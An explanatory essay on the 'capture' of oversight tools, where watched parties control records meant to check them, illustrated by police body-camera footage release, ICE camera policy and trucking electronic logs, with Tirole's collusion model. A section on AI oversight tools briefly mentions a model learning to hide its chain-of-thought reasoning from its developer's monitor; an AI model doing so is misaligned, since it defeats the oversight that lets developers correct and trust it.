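# How oversight tools come to serve those they were meant to watch

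## What capture of an oversight tool means

An oversight tool is a record, inspection or report that lets people check one party's conduct on behalf of another. Examples include police body cameras, financial audits, internet companies' transparency reports and computer activity logs. Capture occurs when the party under scrutiny controls such a tool and uses it for its own ends, at the expense of the people the tool should protect.

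In an invented case, families complain that staff at a care home handle residents roughly at night. The home puts cameras in the corridors and tells the families that the footage will settle any future complaint. The manager keeps the recordings. Months later, a woman asks about bruises on her father's arm, and the manager sends her a short clip of her father hitting a carer. She asks for the rest of that night's footage. The manager says the system has already overwritten it.

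The families wanted the cameras because of the home's conduct, so the home is the watched party. The residents are the protected party. The home is also the custodian, the party that holds the record and decides who may see it. Such an overlap is common. Police departments usually store their own officers' body-camera footage, and companies choose and pay the auditors who inspect them. The cameras also watch the night carer, but if the real trouble is that the owners put one carer on a shift that needs three, the footage could also protect the carer. The same person can therefore hold different roles in different checks.

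*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes accountability as a relation between an agent and a forum, in which the forum can request information about what the agent did, discuss it with the agent, and impose a sanction. Kun notes that the forum can often get detailed information only if the agent cooperates. An oversight tool should reduce that dependence. If the watched party is also the custodian, the forum depends on that party again, and both the discussion and the sanction rest on whatever it chose to hand over.

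### A test for capture

A tool counts as captured if it meets three conditions, where A is the watched party and B the protected party:

1. **Purpose.** Those who introduced the tool publicly justified it as a check on A for the benefit of B.
2. **Control.** A controls what the tool collects, who sees the results, or what people take the results to mean.
3. **Expense.** The use of the tool serves A at B's expense.

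The purpose condition excludes tools that were meant to serve management from the start. A factory's time clock may be hard on the workers, but it has not been captured, because it was never meant to protect them from the factory.

The control condition separates capture from failure. If a power cut wipes the recordings, the home may be relieved, but it did not cause the loss. An auditor who misses a fraud through carelessness has also failed without being captured. Capture and failure can be hard to tell apart from outside. A home that sets its system to overwrite recordings after two days, knowing that families usually take a week to complain, will have the same gap in its records as a home with bad wiring. An article in ProMarket similarly argues that inefficient rules are not, by themselves, evidence that an industry has captured the agency that made them.

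Expense is the hardest condition to apply. Many second uses are harmless, as when the home studies footage of a fall and moves a handrail. Even using footage to clear a carer whom a family has wrongly accused isn't capture, though it serves the home and disappoints the family, because residents are entitled to an honest check but not to win every dispute. A good question for the custodian is whether they would have released the footage if it had supported the accusation.

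Calling a tool captured should take more evidence than people usually demand, if the experience with regulators is a guide. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that observers diagnose capture far too readily. They compare this to convicting a son of murder because neighbours heard him quarrel with his father a few days before the death, when the quarrel only makes him a suspect. They also complain that people who allege capture tend to want the agency abolished, when it might only need repair. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter write that capture is "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional", and the same is surely true of tools. One withheld clip is an instance of capture, but one would want to see a pattern before saying that the cameras as a whole now serve the home.

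### Four forms

The clip in the care-home story is an example of *selective release*, in which the custodian publishes the parts of a record that help it and withholds the rest.

*Redirection* means taking a record that was made to check the watched party and using it as evidence against the protected party. The home would do this if it searched the corridor footage for residents who smoke and then evicted them. The usual defence is a use limit, a rule against using a record for any purpose other than the one it was made for.

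In *shielding*, the watched party cites the existence of an audit, log or report as a defence against blame or further inspection. The home might tell a health inspector that there is no need to visit because it has cameras. Nobody has to look at the footage for this to work. An 1892 letter discussed by Carpenter and Moss is a good description of how shielding would work. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the federal railroad commission. Olney wrote that the commission "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars and senators have since cited the letter as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one interested observer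 expected them to.

The last form is *control of the measure*, in which the watched party decides what the tool counts, and so what it can find. The cameras cover the corridors, but most of the handling happens in bedrooms and bathrooms. Privacy is a decent reason to keep cameras out of those rooms, and having a decent reason helps make this form so hard to challenge. Remedies that work against selective release also fail here. If a court ordered the home to hand over every minute of footage, the families would still learn nothing about what happens in the bedrooms.

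### Tirole's model of the bought supervisor

So far the watched party has held the record itself. Often an outsider holds it instead, and may have a reason to keep quiet about something bad. The economist Jean Tirole published the standard formal explanation in 1986. In his model, a principal wants information about an agent but cannot collect it directly, so a supervisor collects it and reports back. The agent can offer the supervisor something in return for leaving out a finding. In explaining Tirole's 2014 Nobel Prize, the prize committee treats the capture of regulators as one case of this collusion. For an oversight tool, the principal is the protected party or someone acting for it, the agent is the watched party, and the supervisor is the custodian.

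Economists call the agent's offer a bribe, but the Nobel committee notes that the word covers any compensation or favour, such as a lucrative job later on. Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988) applied the model to regulatory agencies and listed other forms a bribe can take: friendships between officials and managers, an industry's restraint in publicly criticising the agency, and campaign money for politicians with influence over the agency.

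In a simplified version, the agent gains an amount *S* if a bad report disappears. It will therefore spend up to *S* on the supervisor. Favours lose value on the way, however, so only a fraction *k* of what the agent spends reaches the supervisor as a benefit. Laffont and Tirole give several reasons for the loss: a cash bribe carries legal risk, an official would rather have the money than the equivalent in entertainment, and doing favours for an industry grates on an official's sense of public service. Honest reporting, meanwhile, earns the supervisor a reward *R*. The agent cannot profitably buy silence when

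*R* ≥ *kS*.

(Laffont and Tirole's own condition has this form. If a firm must spend 1 + λ dollars to give the agency a dollar's worth of benefit, then *k* = 1/(1 + λ).)

Let *S* = 100, *k* = 0.6 and *R* = 50. The agent can deliver at most 60 to the supervisor, which is more than the 50 the supervisor gets for an honest report, so the supervisor suppresses the report. The agent must spend about 83 to provide a favour worth 50 to the supervisor, so any spending between 83 and 100 leaves both better off than an honest report would.

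The principal could raise *R* to 60, so that no favour the agent can afford beats honesty. (At exactly 60 the supervisor is indifferent, and the model assumes a truthful report.) Alternatively, the principal could lower *k* to 0.5, so that the agent's 100 delivers only 50, for instance by prosecuting gifts or banning supervisors from later jobs with the firms they inspected. In the regulatory case, taxes fund the reward. Job bans are also expensive, according to Laffont and Tirole, because people with the relevant expertise are scarce.

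Their paper favours a further option, shrinking *S*. With *k* and *R* at their original values, suppression is no longer worthwhile once the stake falls to about 83. In their setting, Congress shrinks the stake by giving a regulated firm weaker incentives to cut costs. That wastes some money, but it leaves the firm with less profit to protect by hiding how cheaply it could operate. For a camera or an audit, shrinking *S* would mean making a bad report less painful for the watched party, which may also weaken deterrence.

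The incentive needed to keep a custodian honest is largest when the custodian is also the watched party. No value is lost in passing a favour to someone else, so *k* is in effect 1, and the reward for honesty (or the penalty for concealment) has to match the whole stake of 100.

In the model, the agent pays only to hide findings that hurt it, and this carries over very well to oversight tools. A firm with unavoidably high costs, for example, is glad to have the regulator say so. The Nobel Prize committee concludes that supervisors under this pressure tend to become advocates for the agent and pass on only what suggests that its task is difficult. Ordinary incentives are enough to produce this selective release.

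Laffont and Tirole's model still has large gaps, and the main one is that it leaves out redirection. The supervisor can disclose a finding or hide it, the agent gains only from hiding, and nobody turns the evidence against the principal. A higher reward for disclosure would not restrain a custodian who is already eager to disclose footage of a resident misbehaving. The model also leaves out control of the measure, because it takes the supervisor's chance of discovering the truth as given. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) fills part of that gap by letting the agent pay the supervisor in advance to stop monitoring. Finally, the model leaves little room for shielding, because its principal knows the odds that an empty report conceals something and plans accordingly, whereas a real public may assume that an empty report means nothing was wrong.

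### Neighbouring ideas

Regulatory capture is the best-known related idea. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Carpenter and Moss have since defined capture more strictly, as regulation moving consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*).

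Regulatory capture concerns an agency's decisions, while capture of a tool concerns a record or a check, and either can occur without the other. An honest regulator may be working from files that the company has filtered, and a regulator who favours the industry may hold accurate files that a journalist can later use. The test given above also leaves out intent, because outsiders can often establish control from contracts and access rules but can rarely establish motives.

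Function creep is a change in what a data system is for. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it more narrowly, as a change that transforms the system's proper work without people noticing and is therefore open to dispute. In an example from the AI Now Institute, an employer has a system that controls workers' access to company grounds and later uses it to track attendance. This is function creep but not capture, because nobody presented the system as a check on the employer. Redirection usually involves function creep. Selective release does not, because the care home still uses its footage for the original purpose of answering complaints, though it does so dishonestly.

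Michael Power, a scholar of accounting, argued that audits can become rituals that produce reassurance more than knowledge. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) quotes his description of auditing as "an active process of making things auditable", meaning that the organisation and its auditors have to settle what will count as evidence before anyone can check it. An empty ritual need not serve anyone in particular, and it may mislead the firm that pays for it as much as the public. It becomes shielding when the firm controls the ritual and uses the certificate to deflect complaints.

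### The tools for AI

Companies that build AI models (developers) and organisations that put them to use (deployers) are acquiring oversight tools of their own. Some are familiar from other industries. Incident reports describe cases where a system caused harm or nearly did. Audits may be internal or external. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders tend not to find internal audits credible, partly because companies seldom share the results. Usage records show what people asked a system to do and how it responded.

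Other tools are specific to AI. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and a person or a second model can read it for signs of trouble. Interpretability methods try to infer from a model's internal activity what it is representing or computing, and a company can present the results on a dashboard or as an explanation of a decision.

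For all of these tools, the watched party that matters for capture is a company or institution. A model that learns to hide its reasoning from its developer's monitor is a different problem, because there the developer is doing the watching. Capture begins when the developer or deployer decides which parts of the reasoning, the dashboard or the usage records other people can see, and how to use the rest.

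## Police body cameras

Body cameras are small video recorders that police officers wear on their chests. American police forces began buying them in large numbers after 2014, when an officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, an 18-year-old Black man. The officer wore no camera, and witnesses contradicted the police claim of self-defence. Brown's family called for every officer to wear a camera, and some police leaders agreed. President Obama made cameras a central part of his police reforms, and the Justice Department spent more than $184 million on them over the next decade, according to the non-profit newsroom ProPublica.

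In 2013 Judge Shira Scheindlin ruled that the New York police department's stop-and-frisk practices were unconstitutional, and she ordered the department to try out body cameras. She expected the cameras to provide an objective record of each stop and to make both officers and civilians behave better. They would also help people with complaints, who until then had only their word against an officer's.

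When she issued her order, Scheindlin did not anticipate the question of who would control the footage. Most cities left it unsettled too, and the police kept the footage by default. In December 2023, ProPublica reported that departments across the country had delayed releasing footage, released only parts of it or refused to release any. Scheindlin told the reporters that she now thinks the custodian "should always be somebody independent".

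### From recording to release

New York's rules show how much the police department that holds the footage gets to decide. Before the rollout, New York University researchers surveyed residents, who overwhelmingly wanted the footage disclosed. In a separate survey, officers said they feared the recordings would "show a different side of the story". The policy the department issued in April 2017 mostly suited the officers.

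A manual switch let officers choose when to start filming, whereas residents had wanted every interaction recorded from the beginning. A policy scholar explains in The Laconia Daily Sun that the switch has a practical purpose, because the batteries in many models cannot last a ten-hour shift. But it also makes the record depend on the person it is meant to check. In Memphis, some of the officers who beat Tyre Nichols to death in January 2023 took their cameras off, while others beat him with their cameras running.

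The New York policy also let officers facing a complaint watch the footage before giving a statement. An officer who has seen the video knows which claims it would contradict and which events happened out of frame. One defense of the practice is that memory is unreliable, but complainants, whose memories are no better, had to file a records request and wait.

The department's control over editing became clear with the first killing its cameras recorded. In September 2017 a landlord in the Bronx asked police to check on Miguel Richards, a 31-year-old tenant he had not seen for weeks. Officers found Richards standing still in his bedroom with a small folding knife, and about 15 minutes later they shot him. Within a week the department posted a compilation of footage from four officers' cameras. Commissioner James O'Neill wrote to his force that releasing such footage would "help firmly establish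 your restraint in the use of force".

The compilation stopped when the officers fired. Ruth Lowenkron, a disability rights lawyer, asked for the rest of the footage. The department refused and later told a court that it had to protect the privacy of Richards and his family. His parents said nobody had asked them and they wanted all of it published. In June 2019 a judge ordered the department to hand over the full recordings. They showed officers handcuffing the wounded man and turning him over so roughly that his head audibly hit the floor. More than three minutes passed before anyone gave him aid.

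The department's own investigators had seen everything long before. In a September 2018 report, they judged the shooting justified but also concluded that Richards had posed no immediate threat and that two officers had broken policy by acting without a supervisor's permission. They recommended disciplinary charges, but O'Neill overruled them and docked each officer three days' holiday for stopping for pizza on the way to the call. This is a clear example of selective release. The department held the whole record, published the part that suited its account within a week, and kept withholding the rest even after its own investigators had found fault with the officers.

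The department could also benefit from releasing footage slowly. In April 2019 an officer killed Kawaski Trawick, another man in a mental health crisis, in his Bronx apartment. Trawick's family complained to the Civilian Complaint Review Board, the city agency that investigates police misconduct. Nobody had edited or destroyed the video, but the board did not get all of it until January 2021. By then a judge had found that the department was withholding it from Lowenkron's organisation in bad faith. State law requires disciplinary charges within 18 months of an incident. The board missed the deadline, and a police department judge cited this when she recommended no discipline, despite her "serious doubts" about the shooting.

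When the board received footage, the footage roughly doubled the chance that investigators could decide a case on its merits. But the board calculated in 2020 that in almost one in five cases, the department had said footage did not exist when it did. Investigators also had to promise not to pursue unrelated misconduct they noticed in a video. The department had thus obtained for itself the kind of limit that normally protects civilians from whoever holds the footage.

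### What the public gets to see

South Carolina became the first state to require body cameras in 2015, two months after an officer there shot Walter Scott in the back as he ran away. A bystander's video had contradicted the police account. Governor Nikki Haley signed the law with Scott's family standing behind her. Under the law, the footage is "not a public record subject to disclosure", so departments may release it but don't have to. One sheriff's office told reporters, "We never release that footage." From January to early December 2023, police in the state killed at least 19 people and released footage in three of those cases.

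ProPublica examined all 101 known killings by US police in June 2022. Body-camera video existed for 79 of them. More than a year later, the authorities or the victims' families had released it in 33 cases. ProPublica requested the other 46 videos. Agencies refused or did not respond in 26 cases and asked for a fee in 14 (nearly $16,000 in one Florida county), while six departments provided the footage for free.

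New York promised in 2020 to publish video of serious incidents within 30 days. Of the 380 such incidents since then, it released video of 64, two of them within 30 days. The police department cited privacy, local laws and unspecified policies.

These counts show that departments withhold videos, but not whether they favor flattering ones when they choose what to release. A department that published a random third of its videos would keep a lot from the public, but it would not mislead anyone about how its officers usually behave. The evidence that departments choose flattering footage comes from individual cases like Richards's. In Raleigh, North Carolina, police released an edited video that supported their account that a man on drugs had threatened them with a knife. According to an advocate who worked on the case, the full video, released under public pressure, showed officers chasing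 the man and shooting him in front of his family. Lawyers and reporters pursue the cases that look suspicious, so these examples can't be used to estimate how often departments release footage selectively.

Some cities do better at using footage to oversee the police. Chicago's police oversight agency can log in to the video system directly, and its investigators have used footage to get officers fired. New Orleans, under federal supervision, hired four auditors to review recordings and check whether supervisors were flagging bad conduct. The city's oversight agency reported in 2020 that use of force and complaints had both fallen, which the police attributed partly to the cameras. So much else was changing in New Orleans at the time that it's hard to know how much the cameras contributed. In New York, by contrast, supervisors who reviewed a sample of filmed stops approved every one, but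 a court monitor who watched the same footage found 37% of the stops unconstitutional.

### Footage as evidence against civilians

Prosecutors were quick to use body camera footage. *Body Worn Cameras and the Courts* (Merola, Lum and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of 321 lead prosecutors across the country about their offices' use of it. Where police had cameras, 92.6% of offices had used the footage to prosecute a private citizen, and 8.3% had used it to prosecute a police officer.

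Merola and colleagues warn that the two percentages are not directly comparable, because prosecutors charge far more citizens than officers. An office that handles thousands of ordinary cases a year and charges an officer once a decade would show the same gap even if it used footage at every opportunity. Detecting bias would require knowing how often prosecutors used the footage they had in each kind of case. The answers about expectations are more informative. Among respondents, 62.7% said the footage was more likely to help the prosecution, and 58.3% expected more convictions.

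Convicting someone using video of them committing the crime isn't capture. Scheindlin had promised an objective record and expected cameras to restrain both police and civilians. Police should also protect civilians from each other. Morrow, Katz and Choate (2016) found that intimate partner violence cases with camera footage were more likely to lead to an arrest and to charges.

It is more worrying when the police can use footage freely and the person on the other side cannot, which is roughly how New York's rules for complaints work. This imbalance may also matter when an officer is the alleged victim. *The prosecutor's cut* (Petersen, Galvin and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 30,000 prosecutions in Baltimore and found that the existence of footage affected guilty pleas, sentences and decisions to drop cases. The effects were strongest for a few kinds of case, including crimes against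 police officers, according to the American Society of Criminology's *Evidence From Body-Worn Cameras Has Significant Effects* (2026). When an officer is the accuser, that officer may also have decided when to start recording.

### Whether officers behave differently on camera

The best experiment on officers' behaviour is reported in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019). Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock worked with the police in Washington, DC, to randomly assign 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without, then compared the two groups' records over about seven months. Officers largely kept to their assignments. Those with cameras uploaded about 665 videos each a year, compared with 14 for those without.

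The cameras had no detectable effect on police use of force. The best estimate was an increase of 74 uses of force per 1,000 officers per year, with a standard error of 87, so the data are consistent with anything from a decrease of about 97 to an increase of about 245. Complaints did not change significantly either.

The cameras may have had an effect that the trial missed. Officers with and without cameras often answered the same calls, so the comparison group was sometimes filmed too. But Yokum and colleagues found no drop in force or complaints across both groups after the cameras arrived. Bystanders' phones may have already changed how officers behaved, but the cameras also had no effect at night, when fewer people are filming. Failure to press record doesn't explain the lack of effect, because it was not much of a problem in Washington.

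*Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the wider research and also found no clear or consistent effect on most behaviour. Complaints sometimes fall, but the review could not determine whether officers were behaving better or people were just complaining less.

None of this is evidence of capture, because cameras might also fail to deter misconduct under an honest custodian. More recent research is also more favourable. *Learning About Police Bias* (Harrington and Shaffer, 2026) cites three large studies, published between 2021 and 2024, in which cameras substantially reduced deadly force, and another that found fewer complaints. These results are compatible with the Washington trial, because police killings are rare and seven months in one city would produce too few to reveal even a large reduction.

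### The courts in North Carolina

Harrington and Shaffer's own study is the strongest evidence that cameras can help the people police arrest. It covers North Carolina, where police forces adopted cameras at different times between 2014 and 2019. Greensboro, for example, got them in 2014 and Raleigh in 2018, so in the years between, Raleigh gives some idea of what would have happened in Greensboro without cameras.

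Harrington and Shaffer measure how much the incarceration rate changed in each county after it adopted cameras, and subtract the change over the same period in counties without them. This removes the effects of permanent differences between counties and of statewide trends. It gives the right answer only if rates in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the cameras. There are decent reasons to believe they would have. Council minutes suggest that funding, rather than local politics, determined when a county got its cameras, and the rates did move in parallel beforehand. The results also hold when counties that had just elected a new sheriff are excluded.

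After police adopted body cameras, the rate at which courts sent Black residents to prison fell by 10.5%, or about 29 fewer sentences a year for every 100,000 Black residents. The rate for white residents did not change significantly. Arrests of Black residents also fell, but nearly all of that drop was in minor charges that almost never lead to prison. Harrington and Shaffer calculate that changes in arrests explain only about 16% of the fall in incarceration, and that prosecutors' and courts' later decisions on charges, dismissals and sentences explain the other 84%.

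Before cameras, prosecutors usually had to rely on officers' written reports. One prosecutor described a report that cited a man's "furtive movements" to justify stopping him, but in the video "the guy was just sitting there". In a survey of 203 prosecutors, those who had worked with footage for longer trusted police reports less and attributed more of the racial gap in the justice system to bias. Harrington and Shaffer estimate that this learning accounts for roughly a quarter of the total effect. They also found that before cameras, the prosecutors who most trusted police reports produced larger racial gaps in incarceration than sceptical colleagues with similar cases, and that this difference disappeared with cameras.

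Prosecutors and defence lawyers in North Carolina routinely receive the footage, which may be why the cameras worked. A judge told the researchers that the lawyers watch it in every case where it exists. Most of the effect came after arrest, which fits this explanation well. It also fits that one prosecutor treats missing video as a warning sign and often as grounds for dropping the case. In Tirole's terms, the custodian now has more to lose from concealment. A police department that withholds footage from this prosecutor can lose a conviction, which is worse than the bad press it might get for withholding footage from a newspaper.

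Still, the study cannot isolate the effect of sharing, because it has no group of counties where police got cameras but did not share the footage. Officers may simply have started writing more accurate reports, as Harrington and Shaffer acknowledge, although fear that someone would check the video is a likely reason. An earlier study in Virginia, by contrast, found fewer low-level arrests but little change in conviction or incarceration among people whom police did arrest. Harrington and Shaffer reply that if cameras eliminate trivial arrests, the remaining cases are more serious on average, which could hide a real fall in incarceration. That reasoning seems right, but it doesn't show that such a fall occurred in Virginia.

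North Carolina now requires a court order before police can publish footage, but this doesn't settle whether the benefits depended on publication. ProPublica reports that legislators tightened the rules after 2020, and the court records in the study end in 2019.

Routine sharing with both sides is the most plausible explanation for the result, but it is not established. Such sharing would also help only some of the people whom cameras should protect. Richards and Trawick were dead and never faced charges, so they had no defence lawyers to receive the video. Someone whom officers rough up and then release is in much the same position. For people who do end up in court, however, the study is good evidence that cameras have not mainly become a tool for the prosecution. Fewer Black residents of North Carolina went to prison, although the lead prosecutors of 2016 had expected more convictions.

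### ICE and the "best interests of the agency"

In 2026 the argument over custody turned to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. In July its officers shot and killed a homebuilder in Houston and a motorist in Maine, and no body camera recorded either shooting. The agency was already under pressure to equip its officers with cameras, and it bought $30.9 million of camera equipment that month.

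In its February 2025 directive on body camera footage, ICE (2025) states that cameras may "promote public trust". After a death or serious injury, a committee that includes senior ICE officials and lawyers reviews the video and recommends whether to release it promptly, ideally within 72 hours. The Associated Press (2026) reported that prompt release requires a finding that it is "in the best interests of the agency". The director can also withhold footage indefinitely in "specific and compelling circumstances", which the policy does not define. Christopher Schneider, a sociologist who studies body cameras, said that many police forces release footage selectively but, unlike ICE, seldom put it in writing.

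ICE objected that the report had confused a rule about fast release with its general power to release footage, and said its restrictions protect privacy and investigations. The Associated Press, in *ICE says it expects to equip every field officer with body cameras* (2026), replied that its story had never claimed the rule covered all footage. ICE is right that video could still be released later through another process. But the disputed rule covers the most serious incidents during the first few days, when the public is forming its view of what happened, and it bases release on ICE's own interest. Only a run of cases can show whether ICE will publish the flattering videos and withhold the rest.

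A case at ICE's sister agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), gives some reason for concern. Officers' cameras recorded the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, and seven months later CBP had still not released the video. The video contradicted the administration's initial account of his death, according to WNYC's *ICE says it has enough body cameras now* (2026).

ICE's control begins even earlier, when officers turn on their cameras. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Federal Law Enforcement* (2026), a review of both agencies' cameras. It recommended that ICE add controls such as automatic activation, which could start a camera when a vehicle's emergency lights are turned on, for instance. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs both agencies, accepted six of GAO's seven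 recommendations but rejected this one (Kimery, 2026, *DHS rejects automatic activation of ICE body cameras despite GAO warning*). The department said that cameras might record sensitive conversations with informants or victims without authorisation (Santana, 2026, *ICE rejects suggestion that its officers wear body cameras that automatically activate*).

The privacy concern is legitimate, since a victim may well be in the room when an officer draws a gun. But GAO had argued for automatic activation mainly in unplanned incidents unrelated to sensitive operations. Manríquez (2026) points out in *ICE's Body Cameras Have an Off Switch* that CBP already uses automatic triggers and that ICE buys its cameras from the same manufacturer. It is hard to see why the risk to informants should be acceptable at CBP but not at ICE.

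Confusion about the rules probably explains some of ICE's missing footage. Officers told GAO that they did not know whether to record vehicle searches or the transport of detainees, and staff at one office were so unsure of the rules that they had not started using their cameras even after training. Clearer instructions would help with that, but they would do less about officers who know the rules and leave their cameras off. From the start of the programme to September 2025, ICE did not reprimand any officers for breaking its camera rules.

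## Electronic driving logs in trucks

The electronic logging device in an American truck connects to the engine and records driving time automatically, unlike a police body camera, which usually records only when an officer switches it on. Since December 2017, federal rules have required most long-haul drivers to use one of these logging devices. The trucking company (the carrier) buys the device and keeps the data, which it can use to manage the driver as well as to obey the law.

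### Tired drivers and false logs

To keep exhausted drivers off the road, federal rules generally limit freight drivers to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour working day, followed by 10 hours off. Breaking these limits can pay, because long-haul drivers often earn more by covering more miles, and a carrier whose drivers skip sleep delivers more freight with the same trucks. Before electronic logs, drivers recorded their hours on paper. These paper logs were so easy to falsify that people often called them "comic books" (Lockridge, 2026, *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*).

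Electronic logs both monitor drivers and protect them. An inspector can read a driver's log at the roadside and order a driver who is over the limit to stop. But the hours rules also restrain carriers, which must not push drivers past the limits and must check that drivers comply. The logs are therefore a check on the carriers that keep them as well as on drivers. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, made the devices compulsory in a rule published in December 2015, *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents*. In it, the agency argued that a better record of drivers' time would protect them from pressure to break the limits.

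FMCSA expected the rule to prevent 1,844 crashes and save 26 lives a year. It estimated the total benefit at about $3 billion a year, but $2.4 billion of that was savings on paperwork. It valued the reduction in crashes at less than $0.6 billion and put the costs at more than $1.8 billion, so the safety benefits alone would not have covered the costs.

### How the device records hours

The device reads from the engine's computer whether the engine is on, whether the truck is moving, how far it has gone and how long the engine has run. When the truck moves, the device records driving time. After the truck has stood still for five minutes, the device prompts the driver for an update, and if the driver doesn't respond within a minute, it switches the log to "on duty, not driving". Drivers enter other time by hand, such as time off duty or in the sleeper berth.

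The engine link makes driving time hard to fake, but a driver can still record two hours of loading as rest. FMCSA therefore also requires carriers to keep up to eight supporting documents for each working day, such as delivery paperwork, receipts and messages from dispatchers.

The rule gives drivers some control over the record. A carrier can propose a correction, but the driver has to approve it, every change needs a written reason, and the original entry stays in the file. No one is supposed to be able to shorten recorded driving time. Drivers can usually see at least the past week of their own logs without asking the carrier, and six months of them on request. People who filed complaints against New York police officers had no comparable rights.

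The logging device records the truck's position at least once an hour while it is moving, and inspectors see that position only to within about a mile. The American Trucking Associations (ATA), the carriers' trade body, favored this imprecision because it would keep the police from learning, for example, that a driver had visited a medical specialist. ATA also argued that carriers' need to monitor their trucks outweighs drivers' privacy. But FMCSA set no limit on how precisely a carrier may track its own trucks, so an employer can follow a driver live on a map.

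### From a legal log to a management system

Karen Levy argues in *Labor Under Many Eyes* that the electronic log mandate gave employers a foundation for much wider surveillance of their drivers. Levy, who teaches information science at Cornell University, spent almost three years researching truckers' working lives and talked to hundreds of them in 11 states, according to FreightWaves' *Book by Cornell professor takes skeptical look at ELDs, surveillance*.

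Levy's argument begins with the legal requirement that carriers buy a logging device. Vendors often sell the log as one module of a larger fleet-management system. Levy compares this to a government order that every worker carry a phone that makes calls. Hardly anyone sells a phone that only makes calls, so in practice every worker would have to carry a smartphone.

Once a carrier has paid for the logging system, it has little reason not to use the other features. Managers can see how fast a driver is going, how much fuel the truck burns and whether it has left the route the software suggested. Some systems add cameras that track the driver's eyelids for signs of tiredness. The data are also valuable to insurers, and to firms that sell truckers services such as overnight parking reservations.

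Levy calls this *surveillance interoperability*. Governments, employers and other companies want different things from the data, but their systems fit together, so one box in the cab can serve them all, and each system makes the others easier to build. The mandate also gives a carrier a legal reason to install that box. Levy points out that regulators knew this, since they based some of their cost-benefit calculations on full-featured systems. Large carriers could absorb the cost more easily and learn more from analysing a whole fleet. She argues that they backed the mandate partly because it gave them an advantage over small carriers. She also describes the effect on trucking culture, in which people who took the job for its independence now have the police, their boss and the insurer watching them at once.

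This seems to be only partly a case of redirection. A record meant to restrain carriers does help them discipline drivers, but much of the data Levy describes, including speed, fuel use and eyelid movements, was never part of the legal log. The log contributes hours and rough locations, and the mandate helps sell the equipment that collects everything else. The mandate can't explain all of the monitoring, because many of the largest carriers had installed logging devices years before they had to. It probably made the most difference at smaller carriers that would not otherwise have bought any equipment.

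A manager who tells a driver to slow down may annoy the driver, but everyone else on the road benefits, and the driver may too. The argument that carriers have captured the logs is much stronger when a carrier uses the data to keep a tired driver moving. Levy expects compliance monitoring to support wider surveillance in other regulated industries too, and employers' logs of what staff ask AI systems to do could develop in the same way.

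### The ban on harassment

Congress anticipated part of this problem in 1988, when it required any rule on monitoring devices in trucks to ensure that carriers did not use them to harass drivers. Carriers could still use the devices to monitor productivity. In 2010 FMCSA issued a rule that would have required carriers with serious hours violations to install the devices. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who own their vehicles, challenged the rule in court.

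The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down in August 2011 because FMCSA had not dealt with harassment. Judge Diane Wood wrote that the word "harass" appeared only once in the rulemaking, Courthouse News reported. She said carriers had pressed tired drivers to keep going because a device could send the carrier data in real time. The rule did not require live reporting, but "the technology certainly allows it". The court told FMCSA that any new rule had to address the distinction between productivity and harassment and describe "what precisely it is that will prevent harassment", according to Overdrive's *Appeals court vacates EOBR regulation on ruling it does not protect drivers*.

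In 2012 Congress ordered FMCSA to make the devices mandatory. It kept the ban on harassment but deleted the sentence that allowed productivity monitoring. FMCSA concluded from the deletion that it no longer needed to explain where productivity monitoring ends and harassment begins, though the deletion could also suggest that Congress had become less supportive of such monitoring. The agency then put the permission back in its own rule, under which the ban does not stop a carrier from using the technology to monitor a driver's productivity, provided no harassment results (FindLaw's *Harassment of drivers prohibited* has the text). OOIDA sued again, but in October 2016 the same court upheld the new rule, holding that FMCSA had sufficiently protected drivers from harassment and adequately considered the confidentiality of their data (McGuireWoods, *Seventh Circuit Denies Challenge to FMCSA Electronic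 Logging Device Rule*, 2016).

Under the rule, a carrier harasses a driver if it uses information from the device in a way that it knew, or should have known, would make the driver exceed the hours limits or drive while ill or dangerously tired. It is harassment only if the driver actually does so. Suppose a dispatcher sees on a screen that a driver has parked with two hours of legal driving time left. If she says she is exhausted, the dispatcher orders her to continue, and she does, the carrier has harassed her, even if nobody threatened or punished her.

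If a driver refuses a dispatcher's demand to drive and stays parked, the demand does not count as harassment, because she has broken no rule. She may still have a complaint if the dispatcher threatened to withhold work, since a separate ban on coercion covers such threats. FMCSA's *What are the differences between harassment and coercion?* (2017) describes that ban as much broader than the one on harassment.

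Suppose a well-rested driver wants to stop early because the next truck stop may be full. The harassment rule does not protect her. Drivers had told FMCSA they feared carriers would use live data to make them drive every permitted minute. The agency acknowledged the concern and replied that the practice breaks none of its rules, as long as the carrier does not compel anyone to drive while ill, tired or over the hours limit.

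OOIDA called the need for an underlying violation a "giant loophole". This requirement also makes complaining awkward, because a driver who reports harassment must also admit to breaking the law. FMCSA answered that it needed an objective test and lacked the resources to investigate everything a driver might regard as harassment. That is a fair reason to have a clear test, but the one it chose leaves out most of what an employer would want to do with the data.

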